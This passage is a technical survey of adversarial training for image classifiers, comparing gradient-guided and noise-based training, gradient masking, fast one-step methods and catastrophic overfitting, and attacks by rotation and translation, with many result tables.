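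The robustness figures deserve less weight than those for ordinary digits. The 70,000 guided test images came from the same family of methods as the guided training images, which favours the networks trained on guided images. Rozsa and colleagues also computed the test images against the original networks and kept them fixed, so the figures don't show how well the retrained networks would resist a new attack computed from their own weights. The random digits included small rotations and distortions, which are a different kind of perturbation from gradient-based changes to individual pixels.

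### Multi-step training and its price

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues extended guided training to multi-step attacks and to colour photographs. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Fu, Chen and colleagues used the same method on another wide residual network, a common type of image classifier. With ordinary training, the network had a natural accuracy of 95.4% and a robust accuracy of 0% under PGD. Guided training with PGD lowered natural accuracy to 86.8% and raised robust accuracy to 51.2%.

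RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack, tracks the progress since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The newest entries date from 2024, and on each of three datasets, the most robust network is one whose developers applied a method called MeanSparse to it after training.

| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy of the leader | Its natural accuracy | Best ordinary model |
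|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of CIFAR-10's ten. The last column overstates how much accuracy models lose by becoming robust, because the best ordinary models often have a different design and more training data. When Bunzel compared only networks with identical architectures, adversarially trained models lost an average of 7.9 points of natural accuracy on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. But FGSM training reduced the error on unaltered digits from 1.14% to 0.78% in the enlarged maxout network of 2014.

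Models without adversarial training do far worse under the same attack. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of many image classifiers, AutoAttack reduces nearly all of them to below 10% accuracy.

Training the leading models takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 using 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The gradient search and the extra passes in their loss accounted for about eight ninths of that computation.

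They also fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict the loss from the size of the network and the amount and quality of its training data. The formulas imply that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computation a developer used, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best run used.

Part of this ceiling comes from the attack, because a strong search at 8/255 can sometimes change what a tiny photograph shows. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong, and their answers imply an average human accuracy of about 90% on the whole attacked test set. They classed 727 of the images as invalid because the original label no longer fitted. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.5%. Three people from one team are a small sample. The finding also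 matters for training, because preliminary tests showed that training attacks can produce invalid images too. When they do, guided training teaches the network a wrong label, which random noise of the same size is unlikely to do.

### Noise with smoothed labels

These costs make an unguided substitute attractive. Shafahi and colleagues proposed one by asking what adversarial training does to a network's scores. Write z_y for the score of the correct class and z_j for the score of another class. If the scores are linear near the image, the smallest change per pixel that makes them equal is

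```
(z_y − z_j)  /  ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_j‖₁
```

A network becomes more robust if the lead in the formula's numerator grows or the slope in its denominator shrinks. For a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the formula predicted 55.0% accuracy under a one-step attack, and the measured accuracy was 56.2%. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training shrinks both the lead and the slope, but shrinks the slope much more. They therefore tried to shrink the scores directly, hoping the slopes would shrink too.

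One of their methods, label smoothing, replaces the target "100% cat" with one that gives every class some probability. Another, logit squeezing, penalizes large scores. On MNIST, neither method alone gave any robustness against PGD. Both became much more effective when combined with Gaussian noise, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to the noise spreading the effect to inputs that don't look like training images. On CIFAR-10, the noise had a standard deviation of 20 or 30 steps of pixel brightness, well above the attack budget of 8.

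Logit squeezing gave the best CIFAR-10 result, with 92.7% natural accuracy and robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD of 52.6% or 48.8%, depending on the loss the attack maximised. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% natural accuracy and 45.8% and 46.9% robust accuracy under the same two attacks. Training it took four times as much computation, equivalent to 640,000 ordinary training steps compared with 160,000 for logit squeezing.

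Stronger attacks reversed the ranking. When Shafahi and colleagues increased the number of PGD steps to 1,000, a similar network fell from 52.3% to 40.9%, and they acknowledged that it was then less robust than the PGD-trained network. They still considered it better against one-step attacks and attacks computed on other networks, but an attacker who has the weights has no reason to use either.

The CIFAR-100 experiment comes closest to a comparison at equal computation. Training took 28.8 hours for logit squeezing with noise and 34.3 hours for adversarial training with two-step PGD. Under 200-step PGD, the squeezed network was 26.0% accurate and the adversarially trained one 16.5%, with natural accuracies of 70.2% and 67.9%. This is the best evidence for the noise method, but two-step training is a weak form of guided training. The squeezed network also lost 11 points as the attack went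 from 7 steps to 200, while the adversarially trained one lost under 4, which suggests that the squeezed network's gradients did not guide the attack well.

### Gradient masking

A defence can hide damaging changes from a gradient attack by masking the network's gradients. The network may contain operations without a useful derivative, behave randomly, or have gradients that shrink to almost nothing. An attacker can often get around this by computing the changes on a similar network with usable gradients and then applying them to the defended one.

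In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) argue that the training loss alone can cause masking, and their main example is label smoothing. Fu and colleagues had tested label smoothing on CIFAR-10 without noise or adversarial examples. Their smoothed target gave the correct class 19% and each of the nine others 9%. A network can meet that target with very similar scores for all classes, and their network's scores stayed within a range of about 0.8, compared with 20 for an ordinary network. An attacker who lowers the correct class's score step by step may then reach a local minimum before another class scores higher, although a search that starts elsewhere would find an error.

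| Attack | Accuracy with label smoothing | Accuracy with PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 86.8% |
| FGSM | 67.2% | 56.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.0% | 52.3% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 73.2% | 51.1% |
| PGD with restarts that target different wrong classes | 25.0% | 50.3% |
| PGD, 100 steps with automatic step sizes | 6.9% | 49.4% |
| PGD from 20 deliberately varied starts | 0.2% | 49.1% |

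Under ordinary PGD, the smoothed network appears far more robust than the PGD-trained one, with higher natural accuracy and no extra computation. Stronger attacks showed that almost none of this robustness was real, while the PGD-trained network lost only about two points between twenty-step PGD and the strongest attack. The table gave reason for doubt even without the stronger attacks, because twenty small steps did less damage than one big step, and a working multi-step search should do more.

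Naseer and colleagues connect this effect to near-random training examples. They started from a random point up to six times the budget away from the image, took one FGSM step, and clipped the result back into the budget. At that distance, the result depends mostly on the random start. With a step of size ε, a pixel moves only ε/6 in the gradient's direction on average, compared with ε when FGSM starts from the original image. A network trained on these examples had 0% robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD, but adding strong label smoothing appeared to raise this to about 75%. Training with a ten-step search instead of a single step made the masking much weaker.

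This evidence weakens the case for noise with smoothed labels but isn't conclusive, because neither study repeated the 2019 recipe exactly. Fu and colleagues used no noise, and Naseer and colleagues used a random start and a gradient step instead of Gaussian noise. Large noise also penalises steep slopes, so some of the 40.9% accuracy that remained after 1,000 attack steps may be real robustness. But the recipe does show signs of masking. One label-smoothed network's accuracy was 53.9% when the attack maximised cross-entropy and 40.7% when it targeted the gap between scores, while the same change in attack shifted the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only about one point.

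Shafahi and colleagues checked for gradient masking. An attack with no limit on perturbation size reduced accuracy to zero, as it should, and plots of the loss along random directions looked smooth. However, random directions are likely to miss those in which a network is vulnerable.

Naseer and colleagues found that some published defences passed the usual checks for masking but still lost much of their accuracy under a better attack. AutoAttack combines several attacks, so masking is less likely to inflate leaderboard scores. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) makes this point about its own results.

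### Random perturbations drawn once

In *Constant Random Perturbations Provide Adversarial Robustness with Minimal Effect on Accuracy*, Chernyak, Raj and colleagues (2021) made a stronger claim for noise, which they used without label smoothing or logit squeezing. Before training, they drew ten random perturbations for each image from a range twice the attack budget and added the altered copies to the training set, where they stayed the same throughout training.

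They trained five CIFAR-10 networks, each with its own draws. Natural accuracy averaged 91.6%, above the 87.3% of Mądry and colleagues. Their robustness comparison with other defences uses the best of the five networks, which scored 55.5% under twenty-step PGD and 51.9% under 100 steps, against 45.8% and 45.1% for Mądry and colleagues. The five networks averaged 46.4% under twenty steps and 40.8% under 100, with a standard deviation of 11 points under 100 steps. On average, they were therefore less robust than PGD training against the 100-step attack.

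The results were more striking on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. With twenty perturbations per image, one network kept 80.2% accuracy under 100-step PGD, compared with 47.5% for PGD training. The first network's accuracy barely changed between 20 and 100 steps, which is reassuring, but running PGD for more steps is not enough to rule out masking. The label-smoothed network of Fu and colleagues was also fairly steady between 20 and 40 steps until attacks from varied starting points broke it, and the tail-weighted model of Zhang and colleagues collapsed under AutoAttack.

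Chernyak and colleagues argue that their method takes the same amount of compute as PGD training, because processing one more noisy copy takes about as long as one more PGD step. That is roughly right for a single pass through the data, where their method processes ten copies of each image and PGD training runs eight forward-backward pairs. But the total also depends on the number of passes, and they trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 700 epochs. It is also unclear why fixed noise should protect better than fresh noise, since fresh draws cover more of the perturbation set and a network can memorise ten fixed points around each image.

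More recent work suggests that training on unguided changes has narrower benefits. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) retrained an ImageNet classifier on photographs, half of them overlaid with semi-transparent coloured shapes generated without model gradients. The classifier became more robust to similar overlays with new shapes, but not with new colours. They didn't train a gradient-guided version for comparison.

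### Robustness from the architecture

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues also challenge guided training in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026), reporting 76.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without any adversarial examples in training. Their network replaces ordinary units with small coupled oscillators. These pull their neighbours towards a consistent state, which may damp a disturbance in a few of them. Before learning the labels, the network learns to predict one randomly altered view of an image from another.

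The figure is slightly above the leaderboard's 75.3%, but it comes from a different test. The oscillators start in random states, so the input gradient varies from run to run, and Habibi and colleagues used a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 runs. The best earlier randomised defence in their comparison scored 71.3% under the same protocol. Their network has lower natural accuracy than the large adversarially trained ones, and its robustness depends on a narrow range of settings. Doubling the dimension of each oscillator from two to four raised natural accuracy and sharply reduced robust accuracy.

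Habibi and colleagues also checked for gradient masking with gradient-free and transferred attacks. Better attacks have often overturned such figures, so this one should be tested with attacks designed for oscillator networks. Even if the figure holds up, random alterations are not the main source of the robustness. The oscillator network reached 65.0% robust accuracy without the prediction stage, while an ordinary network had almost none with it.

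## How few gradient steps are enough, and how one-step training fails

Random noise is attractive mainly because multi-step guidance is slow. Training with seven-step PGD takes about seven times as long as ordinary training. Researchers have shortened training by computing the input gradient during the weight update, and by reducing the search to a single step. Both approaches can come close to the robustness of multi-step training, but one-step training sometimes loses its robustness within a single epoch.

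### Reusing the backward pass

Every weight update already includes a backward pass. Continuing that pass as far as the pixels gives the input gradient for almost no extra computation. The "free" method in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, by Shafahi and colleagues, uses each backward pass to change both the weights and the image:

```
δ = 0
for each batch of images:
    repeat m times:
        run one forward and one backward pass on (x + δ, y)
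        update θ with the weight gradient
        δ = δ + ε · sign(input gradient)
        clip every entry of δ to the range −ε to ε
    keep δ for the next batch
```

A single pass gives only one attack step, so the method trains on the same batch m times before moving on. It divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of weight updates constant. The attack is slightly out of date, because each step uses a gradient from before the latest weight update. On the first repetition, each image carries a perturbation computed for a different image, which is probably not much better than noise.

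| Training on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, 100-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.2% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.8% | 40.4% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.2% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.9% | 45.8% | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.3% | 45.3% | 5,418 |

With m = 8, free training matched seven-step PGD in about a seventh of the time. It took about as long as ordinary training, so unguided training on one random draw per image would not be noticeably faster in this setting. However, repeating batches can reduce natural accuracy. When Shafahi and colleagues repeated them without any attack, small values of m made little difference, while large ones lowered accuracy sharply.

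Free training also weakens the best evidence for noise with logit squeezing, which came from CIFAR-100. On that dataset, free training with m = 8 reached 25.6% robust accuracy under a 100-step attack after 13 hours, almost as much as the squeezed network reached in more than twice the time. Its natural accuracy was about eight points lower, but the squeezed network showed signs of gradient masking, which make its robustness more doubtful.

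On ImageNet with ε = 4/255, free training took 50 hours on four graphics processors and gave a robust accuracy of 31.8%. Training the same network with two-step PGD gave 36.3% but took 174 hours. Free training of a much deeper network, ResNet-152, reached 36.0% in roughly 120 hours, so using some of the saved time to train a larger model can recover most of the difference. However, the larger model also needs more computation each time it runs.

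### One step from a random start

Wong and colleagues asked why free training worked when FGSM training did not, although both take steps of the full size ε. One difference is that free training starts each attack from the perturbation left over from the previous batch. There is little reason for that perturbation to suit a new image, so they guessed that any starting point other than the original image would do. Their version of FGSM starts from a random one:

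```
δ = a uniform random change between −ε and ε
δ = δ + α · sign(∇δ L(θ, x + δ, y))
clip every entry of δ to the range −ε to ε
update θ on (x + δ, y)
```

They tested it on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using a 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts. Every run in the table uses half-precision arithmetic and a short training schedule in which the learning rate rises and then falls.

| Training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
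|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation, step 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.4% | 46.2% | 20.9 |
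| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

The best one-step run matched free training but stayed 4.6 points below seven-step PGD, which took more than five times as long. Wong and colleagues also measured how quickly each method reached 45% robust accuracy. FGSM needed 15 epochs (6.3 minutes), PGD 10 epochs (17.5 minutes), and free training 80 epochs (17.4 minutes). An epoch took 13 seconds with free training, 25 with FGSM, and 105 with PGD. These times nearly match the 1:2:8 ratio expected from the number of forward and backward passes.

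The paper compares its six minutes of training with about 80 hours for the original PGD training. Most of that difference comes from changes other than the number of attack steps. The original run used a larger network and 205 epochs, and seven-step PGD takes only 17.5 minutes with the smaller network, the shorter schedule and half precision. Reducing seven steps to one speeds up training by a factor of less than three.

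A network trained with a weak attack might only appear robust. To check this, Wong and colleagues trained two small digit networks and computed their exact robustness with integer programming, which can prove that no permitted change causes an error, whereas an attack might miss one. At ε = 0.1, this verified 96.8% of test images for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. Exact verification was too slow for larger networks or budgets, so they used attacks to measure robustness on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, FGSM training reached 43.4% robust accuracy in 12 hours, while free training took 52 hours to reach 43.3%, or 39 hours with half precision.

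### Catastrophic overfitting

Two of the one-step runs ended with a robust accuracy of zero. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) documents it in a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. For the first 22 epochs, training seemed to work, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

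A developer who watches only natural accuracy and accuracy under the training attack will think that training has gone well, because the first shows no sign of the failure and the second appears to improve greatly. The standard check is to run PGD periodically on a small batch of training images. If accuracy on that batch suddenly drops, the developer can stop training and keep an earlier version of the network. Wong and colleagues used this method with plain FGSM training and got a robust accuracy of 38.9%, but natural accuracy was only 71.1% because training had ended early.

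Long adversarial training can also cause robust overfitting, a slower decline in robustness on test images but not training images. Catastrophic overfitting destroys robustness on the training images too. In *Make Some Noise*, De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) saw one method's robust accuracy fall from 48.5% to 36.6% over a long run without any collapse.

The budget at which collapse begins depends on the method, the data and the network. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, plain FGSM worked up to ε = 6/255. Adding a random start, with the recommended step of 1.25ε, extended the range to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the random start failed at 8/255. De Jorge and colleagues found that plain FGSM training of VGG-16, which has a different design from ResNet, did not collapse at 8/255 but did at 10/255.

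ImageNet results conflict on whether a random start helps FGSM training. At ε = 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 20.6% robust accuracy with plain FGSM and 0.1% with a random start, while De Jorge and colleagues got 0.1% with plain FGSM and 16.5% with a random start. The training set-ups differed, for example in whether the images changed size during training, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their ImageNet runs, which required a lot of computation. Small details of training may decide whether a network near the threshold collapses.

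### When the loss stops being locally linear

FGSM relies on the loss being close to linear within the budget, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how much the gradient's direction varies there:

```
gradient alignment  =  average of cos( ∇ₓL(x),  ∇ₓL(x + η) )
                       with η drawn at random between −ε and ε per pixel
```

Alignment is 1 when the gradient has the same direction at both points, as it does for a linear loss, and near 0 when the two gradients are almost at right angles. In the run that collapsed around epoch 23, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, and the FGSM and PGD perturbations stopped pointing in similar directions. From then on, FGSM failed to find damaging images, so training on its output could not fix the network's weaknesses.

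The network can lower its training loss in this way because FGSM always moves by the same distance. The network only has to make the loss small where the step lands, and can leave it high in between. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different sizes. The network, trained at ε = 8/255, did well against a step of 6/255 but badly against one of 2/255. They call this "epsilon overfitting". If the loss rose steadily with distance, the network would do better against the smaller step.

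Collapse can also happen in shallow networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it at ε = 10/255 in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, small patterns that the network compares with each patch of the image. One filter had become an edge detector, which strongly amplifies fine-grained noise, and its weights kept growing. Slight noise switched many of the units connected to it on or off, which changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they couldn't find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

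The same analysis suggests that FGSM works at first because the network reaches the nonlinear state only through training. It proves that alignment is at least 0.5 for a wide single-layer network with random weights, and its ResNet-18 started at 0.85.

### What the random start does

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by adding diversity. Plain FGSM moves nearly every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε, so the network never trains on the changes in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on ten-step PGD examples with every pixel pushed to +ε or −ε, which puts each example at a corner of the perturbation set. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training. Training therefore doesn't need images from the interior of the set, at least when a multi-step search chooses the corner.

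They proposed instead that the random start helps by making the perturbation smaller. A pixel that starts at a random position and moves by α often hits the limit and loses part of its step, while another pixel may start on the wrong side and end near zero. The root-mean-square change per pixel is

```
√( ε²/3  +  α²/2  −  α³/(6ε) )
```

For α = 1.25ε this is 0.89ε, or about 7/255 when ε = 8/255. A linear approximation is usually more accurate over a shorter distance, so the gradient is a better guide. If the shorter distance is the only benefit of the random start, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do just as well. With early stopping in every run, plain FGSM with this shorter step reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for plain FGSM with the full step.

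The formula also fits the failed run with a random start and a step of 16/255. With α = 2ε, every pixel ends at the limit wherever it starts, so the perturbation is as large as in plain FGSM. Shrinking the step only partly helps, because the network then trains on weaker perturbations than the attacker can make, and this does more harm as ε grows.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore kept the full step size and added a penalty, λ(1 − gradient alignment), to the training loss. This penalty, which they called GradAlign, trains the network directly to keep its input gradient steady. Because the penalty contains gradients, the weight update has to differentiate through a backward pass, which makes training about three times as slow as ordinary FGSM training.

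| Training on CIFAR-10 | Natural, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Natural, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
| Two-step PGD | 82.2% | 48.4% | 68.7% | 9.9% |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.9% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 33.2% |

The figures are averages over five runs without early stopping. At 8/255, GradAlign didn't justify its extra computation. It takes about as much as six ordinary training steps, whereas two-step PGD takes as much as three and was slightly more robust. At 16/255, two-step PGD collapsed in some runs, and GradAlign was clearly worth the extra computation. AutoAttack lowered the GradAlign network's robust accuracy to 44.5% at 8/255 and 20.6% at 16/255, so its measured robustness was largely real at 8/255 but considerably overstated at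 16/255.

### Stronger noise before the step

De Jorge and colleagues got a similar effect without the penalty. In their method, N-FGSM, the noise is a change to the training image and not part of the attack, so it does not have to fit within the attacker's budget:

```
η = uniform random noise between −k and k        (usually k = 2ε)
x̃ = x + η
x′ = x̃ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x̃, y))                   (usually α = ε)
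update θ on (x′, y), without clipping x′ back to within ε of x
```

With the usual settings, a pixel can change by up to 3ε. Clipping would limit the change to ε, but would also remove much of the gradient step and leave a perturbation closer to pure noise. The method needs the same number of passes as plain FGSM, so it is about three times as fast as GradAlign.

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, averaged over three runs. The cost column gives total training computation relative to an ordinary 30-epoch run, counting forward and backward passes equally. Free training used 96 epochs, and the others used 30.

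| Training | Cost | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 56.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with random start | 2 | 54.9% | 46.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 2 | 56.6% | 48.1% | 41.6% | 36.4% | 27.7% |
| Two-step PGD | 3 | 57.4% | 49.6% | 43.3% | 38.1% | 9.6% |
| Free, m = 8 | 3.2 | 53.2% | 46.0% | 39.9% | 23.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 6 | 56.3% | 48.1% | 40.8% | 34.5% | 26.6% |
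| Ten-step PGD | 11 | 58.9% | 51.3% | 45.0% | 39.9% | 32.2% |

At 8/255, ten-step PGD gained 3.2 points over N-FGSM using five and a half times the computation. Two-step PGD gained about half of that using one and a half times the computation. Most of the benefit of guidance therefore comes from the first gradient step, provided training doesn't collapse. Extra steps help more at large perturbation budgets, where the gap between N-FGSM and ten-step PGD grows to 4.5 points. Under AutoAttack, N-FGSM's robust accuracy was 44.4% at 8/255 and 19.0% at 16/255, both close to GradAlign's.

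N-FGSM makes larger perturbations than plain FGSM, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a random start helps only by shrinking the perturbation. Its root-mean-square change per pixel is √(k²/3 + α²), or 1.53ε with the usual settings, compared with ε for plain FGSM and 0.89ε for FGSM with a random start. Its gradient step alone is as long as plain FGSM's. The loss surfaces of N-FGSM networks nevertheless looked nearly linear, much like those of GradAlign networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion were probably right that one-step training depends on local linearity, but noise seems able to preserve that linearity in more than one way.

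De Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise makes the loss smoother during training, citing Bishop's result that training with noise penalises steep slopes. Bishop's result strictly applies only to small noise, so this mechanism is plausible but not proven.

Larger training perturbations alone do not explain the success. When de Jorge and colleagues raised the random-start method's training budget from 8/255 to 12/255 but tested at 8/255, its robust accuracy fell from 46.1% to zero. The same increase gained GradAlign 2.5 points of robust accuracy but lost it 8.6 points of natural accuracy. Lengthening the gradient step without noise also led to collapse. With a step of 1.25ε, noise of up to 0.5ε gave zero robust accuracy, while noise of up to ε gave 49.7%. With a step of 1.5ε, noise of up to ε was not enough to prevent collapse.

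The noise doesn't need a particular form either. Gaussian noise worked as well as uniform noise with the same standard deviation. De Jorge and colleagues also computed the usual perturbation from a random start and multiplied the change at each pixel by a separate random number between 0 and 1. This random mask prevented collapse at every budget they tried, but it also makes the perturbation much smaller, so both explanations can account for the result. The unmasked method that starts from the previous batch's perturbation succeeded at 8/255 without drawing any fresh noise.

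Noise without a gradient step gave some protection at small perturbation budgets, but de Jorge and colleagues found it ineffective at larger ones. Random perturbations rarely find the directions in which a network is weak, and adding a gradient step solves that problem. The noise, in turn, prevents the network from adapting to a single predictable step. Adding noise requires no extra passes through the network, so a developer can use it to stabilise one-step training even where noise alone would work poorly.

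The default noise level is not always enough. De Jorge and colleagues had to double the noise for a wider network at 16/255 on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, they had to shorten the gradient step at 10/255 and 12/255.

### Collapse in recent work

*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided each CIFAR-10 training batch into four groups by the network's confidence in the correct label, then raised the perturbation budget of one group to 16/255 and left the others at 8/255. Training stayed stable when the network was confident about the images in the raised group, but was much more likely to collapse when that group contained the lowest-confidence images, most of which the network already misclassified.

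When the images were divided more finely, into 32 groups, lowering the budget of the least confident group to 4/255 raised natural accuracy by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47 points. Weaker guidance can therefore be better for some images. If the network already misclassifies an image, a strong attack on it may teach the network to recognise the attack's pattern instead of the object.

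Zhao and colleagues built a one-step method on this finding that softens labels and gives low-confidence images smaller budgets. It reached 60.4% under ten-step PGD at 8/255, but soft labels can inflate PGD results, as the label-smoothing experiments showed. Their AutoAttack comparison of earlier methods is more informative. FGSM with a random start scored 42.8%, N-FGSM 44.5%, and GAT, a one-step method with an additional penalty, 47.7%. Two ten-step methods scored 47.7% and 49.5%, so GAT was within two points of the better one.

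Such comparisons can be misleading if the methods use different networks, schedules or data. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) implemented more than twenty fast methods with the same network designs and training settings, and excluded extra or synthetic data.

Teymourian and colleagues show that success on CIFAR-10 does not reliably carry over to other data. At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, N-FGSM and another recent method, AAER, both fell to 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack on PathMNIST, a collection of small medical images. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, plain FGSM fell to zero, while N-FGSM kept 15.5% and AAER 17.2%. Tuning the earlier methods did not solve the problem, because some had no settings that worked on PathMNIST, and the settings that did work there did much worse on data such as CIFAR-10.

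Their own method, SORA, adjusts the step during training. Like free training, it takes the input gradient from the backward pass of the weight update. It then compares this gradient, g′, with the gradient g from which it computed the attack:

```
v     =  Σ sign(gᵢ) · g′ᵢ  /  Σ |gᵢ|
step  =  the smaller of  2ε  and  0.02 / (1 − v)
```

If the loss is linear, the two gradients are equal, v is 1, and SORA takes the largest step. If the slopes shrink or reverse along the way, v falls and the next step is shorter. SORA averages v over recent batches and moves each pixel by a random amount between zero and the chosen step. On CIFAR-10 it used the largest step almost throughout, but on PathMNIST it kept adjusting the step size. It reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on PathMNIST and 18.6% on ImageNet-100, with higher natural accuracy than N-FGSM or AAER on both.

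Teymourian and colleagues attribute collapse to a lack of variety in the perturbations, which revives part of the explanation that Andriushchenko and Flammarion rejected. In their own PathMNIST tests, however, step size appeared to matter more. Removing the random amount per pixel lowered robust accuracy under ten-step PGD only from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the adaptive step lowered it to 17.2%.

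A developer can also monitor the cosine between these two gradients to detect an approaching collapse without running PGD. In a plain FGSM run on CIFAR-10, the cosine began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. This leaves a short time to reduce the step size or add noise before the network collapses.

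## Rotations and translations, where the gradient is a poor guide

Rotating a photograph by even a few degrees moves edges across pixels, so many pixel values change by far more than 8/255. Gradients are a good guide for pixel perturbations because the loss is nearly linear over small changes, but it may not be over changes this large. Engstrom and colleagues found that trying ten random rotations and shifts did more damage than taking 200 gradient steps.

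### A rugged loss over three numbers

Their perturbation set combines rotations of up to 30 degrees with horizontal and vertical shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. That is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet. Rotated pixels rarely line up with the original grid, so the software computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the nearest old ones. This averaging is differentiable, which lets an attacker compute the slope of the loss with respect to the angle θ:

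```
dL/dθ  =  Σ  (∂L/∂x′i) · (∂x′i/∂θ)        summed over all pixels i
```

The gradient of the loss with respect to the rotation angle is a sum over pixels. Each term is the pixel's effect on the loss times the rate at which the pixel changes as the image turns. Both factors can change quickly when an edge passes over the pixel, so the sum may switch sign many times within 30 degrees.

When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many low local maxima, and on MNIST also large flat regions. Gradient ascent stops at the nearest local maximum, and in flat regions the gradient is almost zero. The angles that fool a network are also scattered, so it may fail at 5 degrees, succeed at 10 and fail again at 20. Local maxima are less of a problem for pixel-based PGD, since different starting points usually lead to similar losses. Engstrom and colleagues suspect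 that the small number of dimensions makes local maxima a serious obstacle for rotations and translations, presumably because a search that reaches a low maximum has few directions in which to leave it.

Having few dimensions helps random search, however. If a fifth of the permitted transformations fool the network on some image, ten random draws include at least one of them 89% of the time. If only one in a hundred does, the chance is about 10%, and a systematic search is safer. Such a search is practical with only three numbers to vary. Engstrom and colleagues tried a grid of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 combinations.

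The table gives the accuracy of networks with standard training. The second column counts forward and backward passes per image.

| Attack | Passes | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random draw | 1 | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 400 | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random draws | 10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

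The gradient attack starts from a random transformation and takes 200 steps, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it lowered accuracy about as much as a single random draw. The steps therefore seem to have added almost nothing. With the same number of passes, the attacker could have checked about half the grid.

### Training on the worst of ten draws

Grid search is too slow to run at every training step, so Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random draws instead. They compared this with random augmentation, which trains on one random draw per image.

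| Training | MNIST, grid | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, natural | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.0% | 92.6% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| Random augmentation | 95.8% | 90.0% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 32.9% |
| Worst-of-10 | 97.3% | 91.3% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 52.8% |

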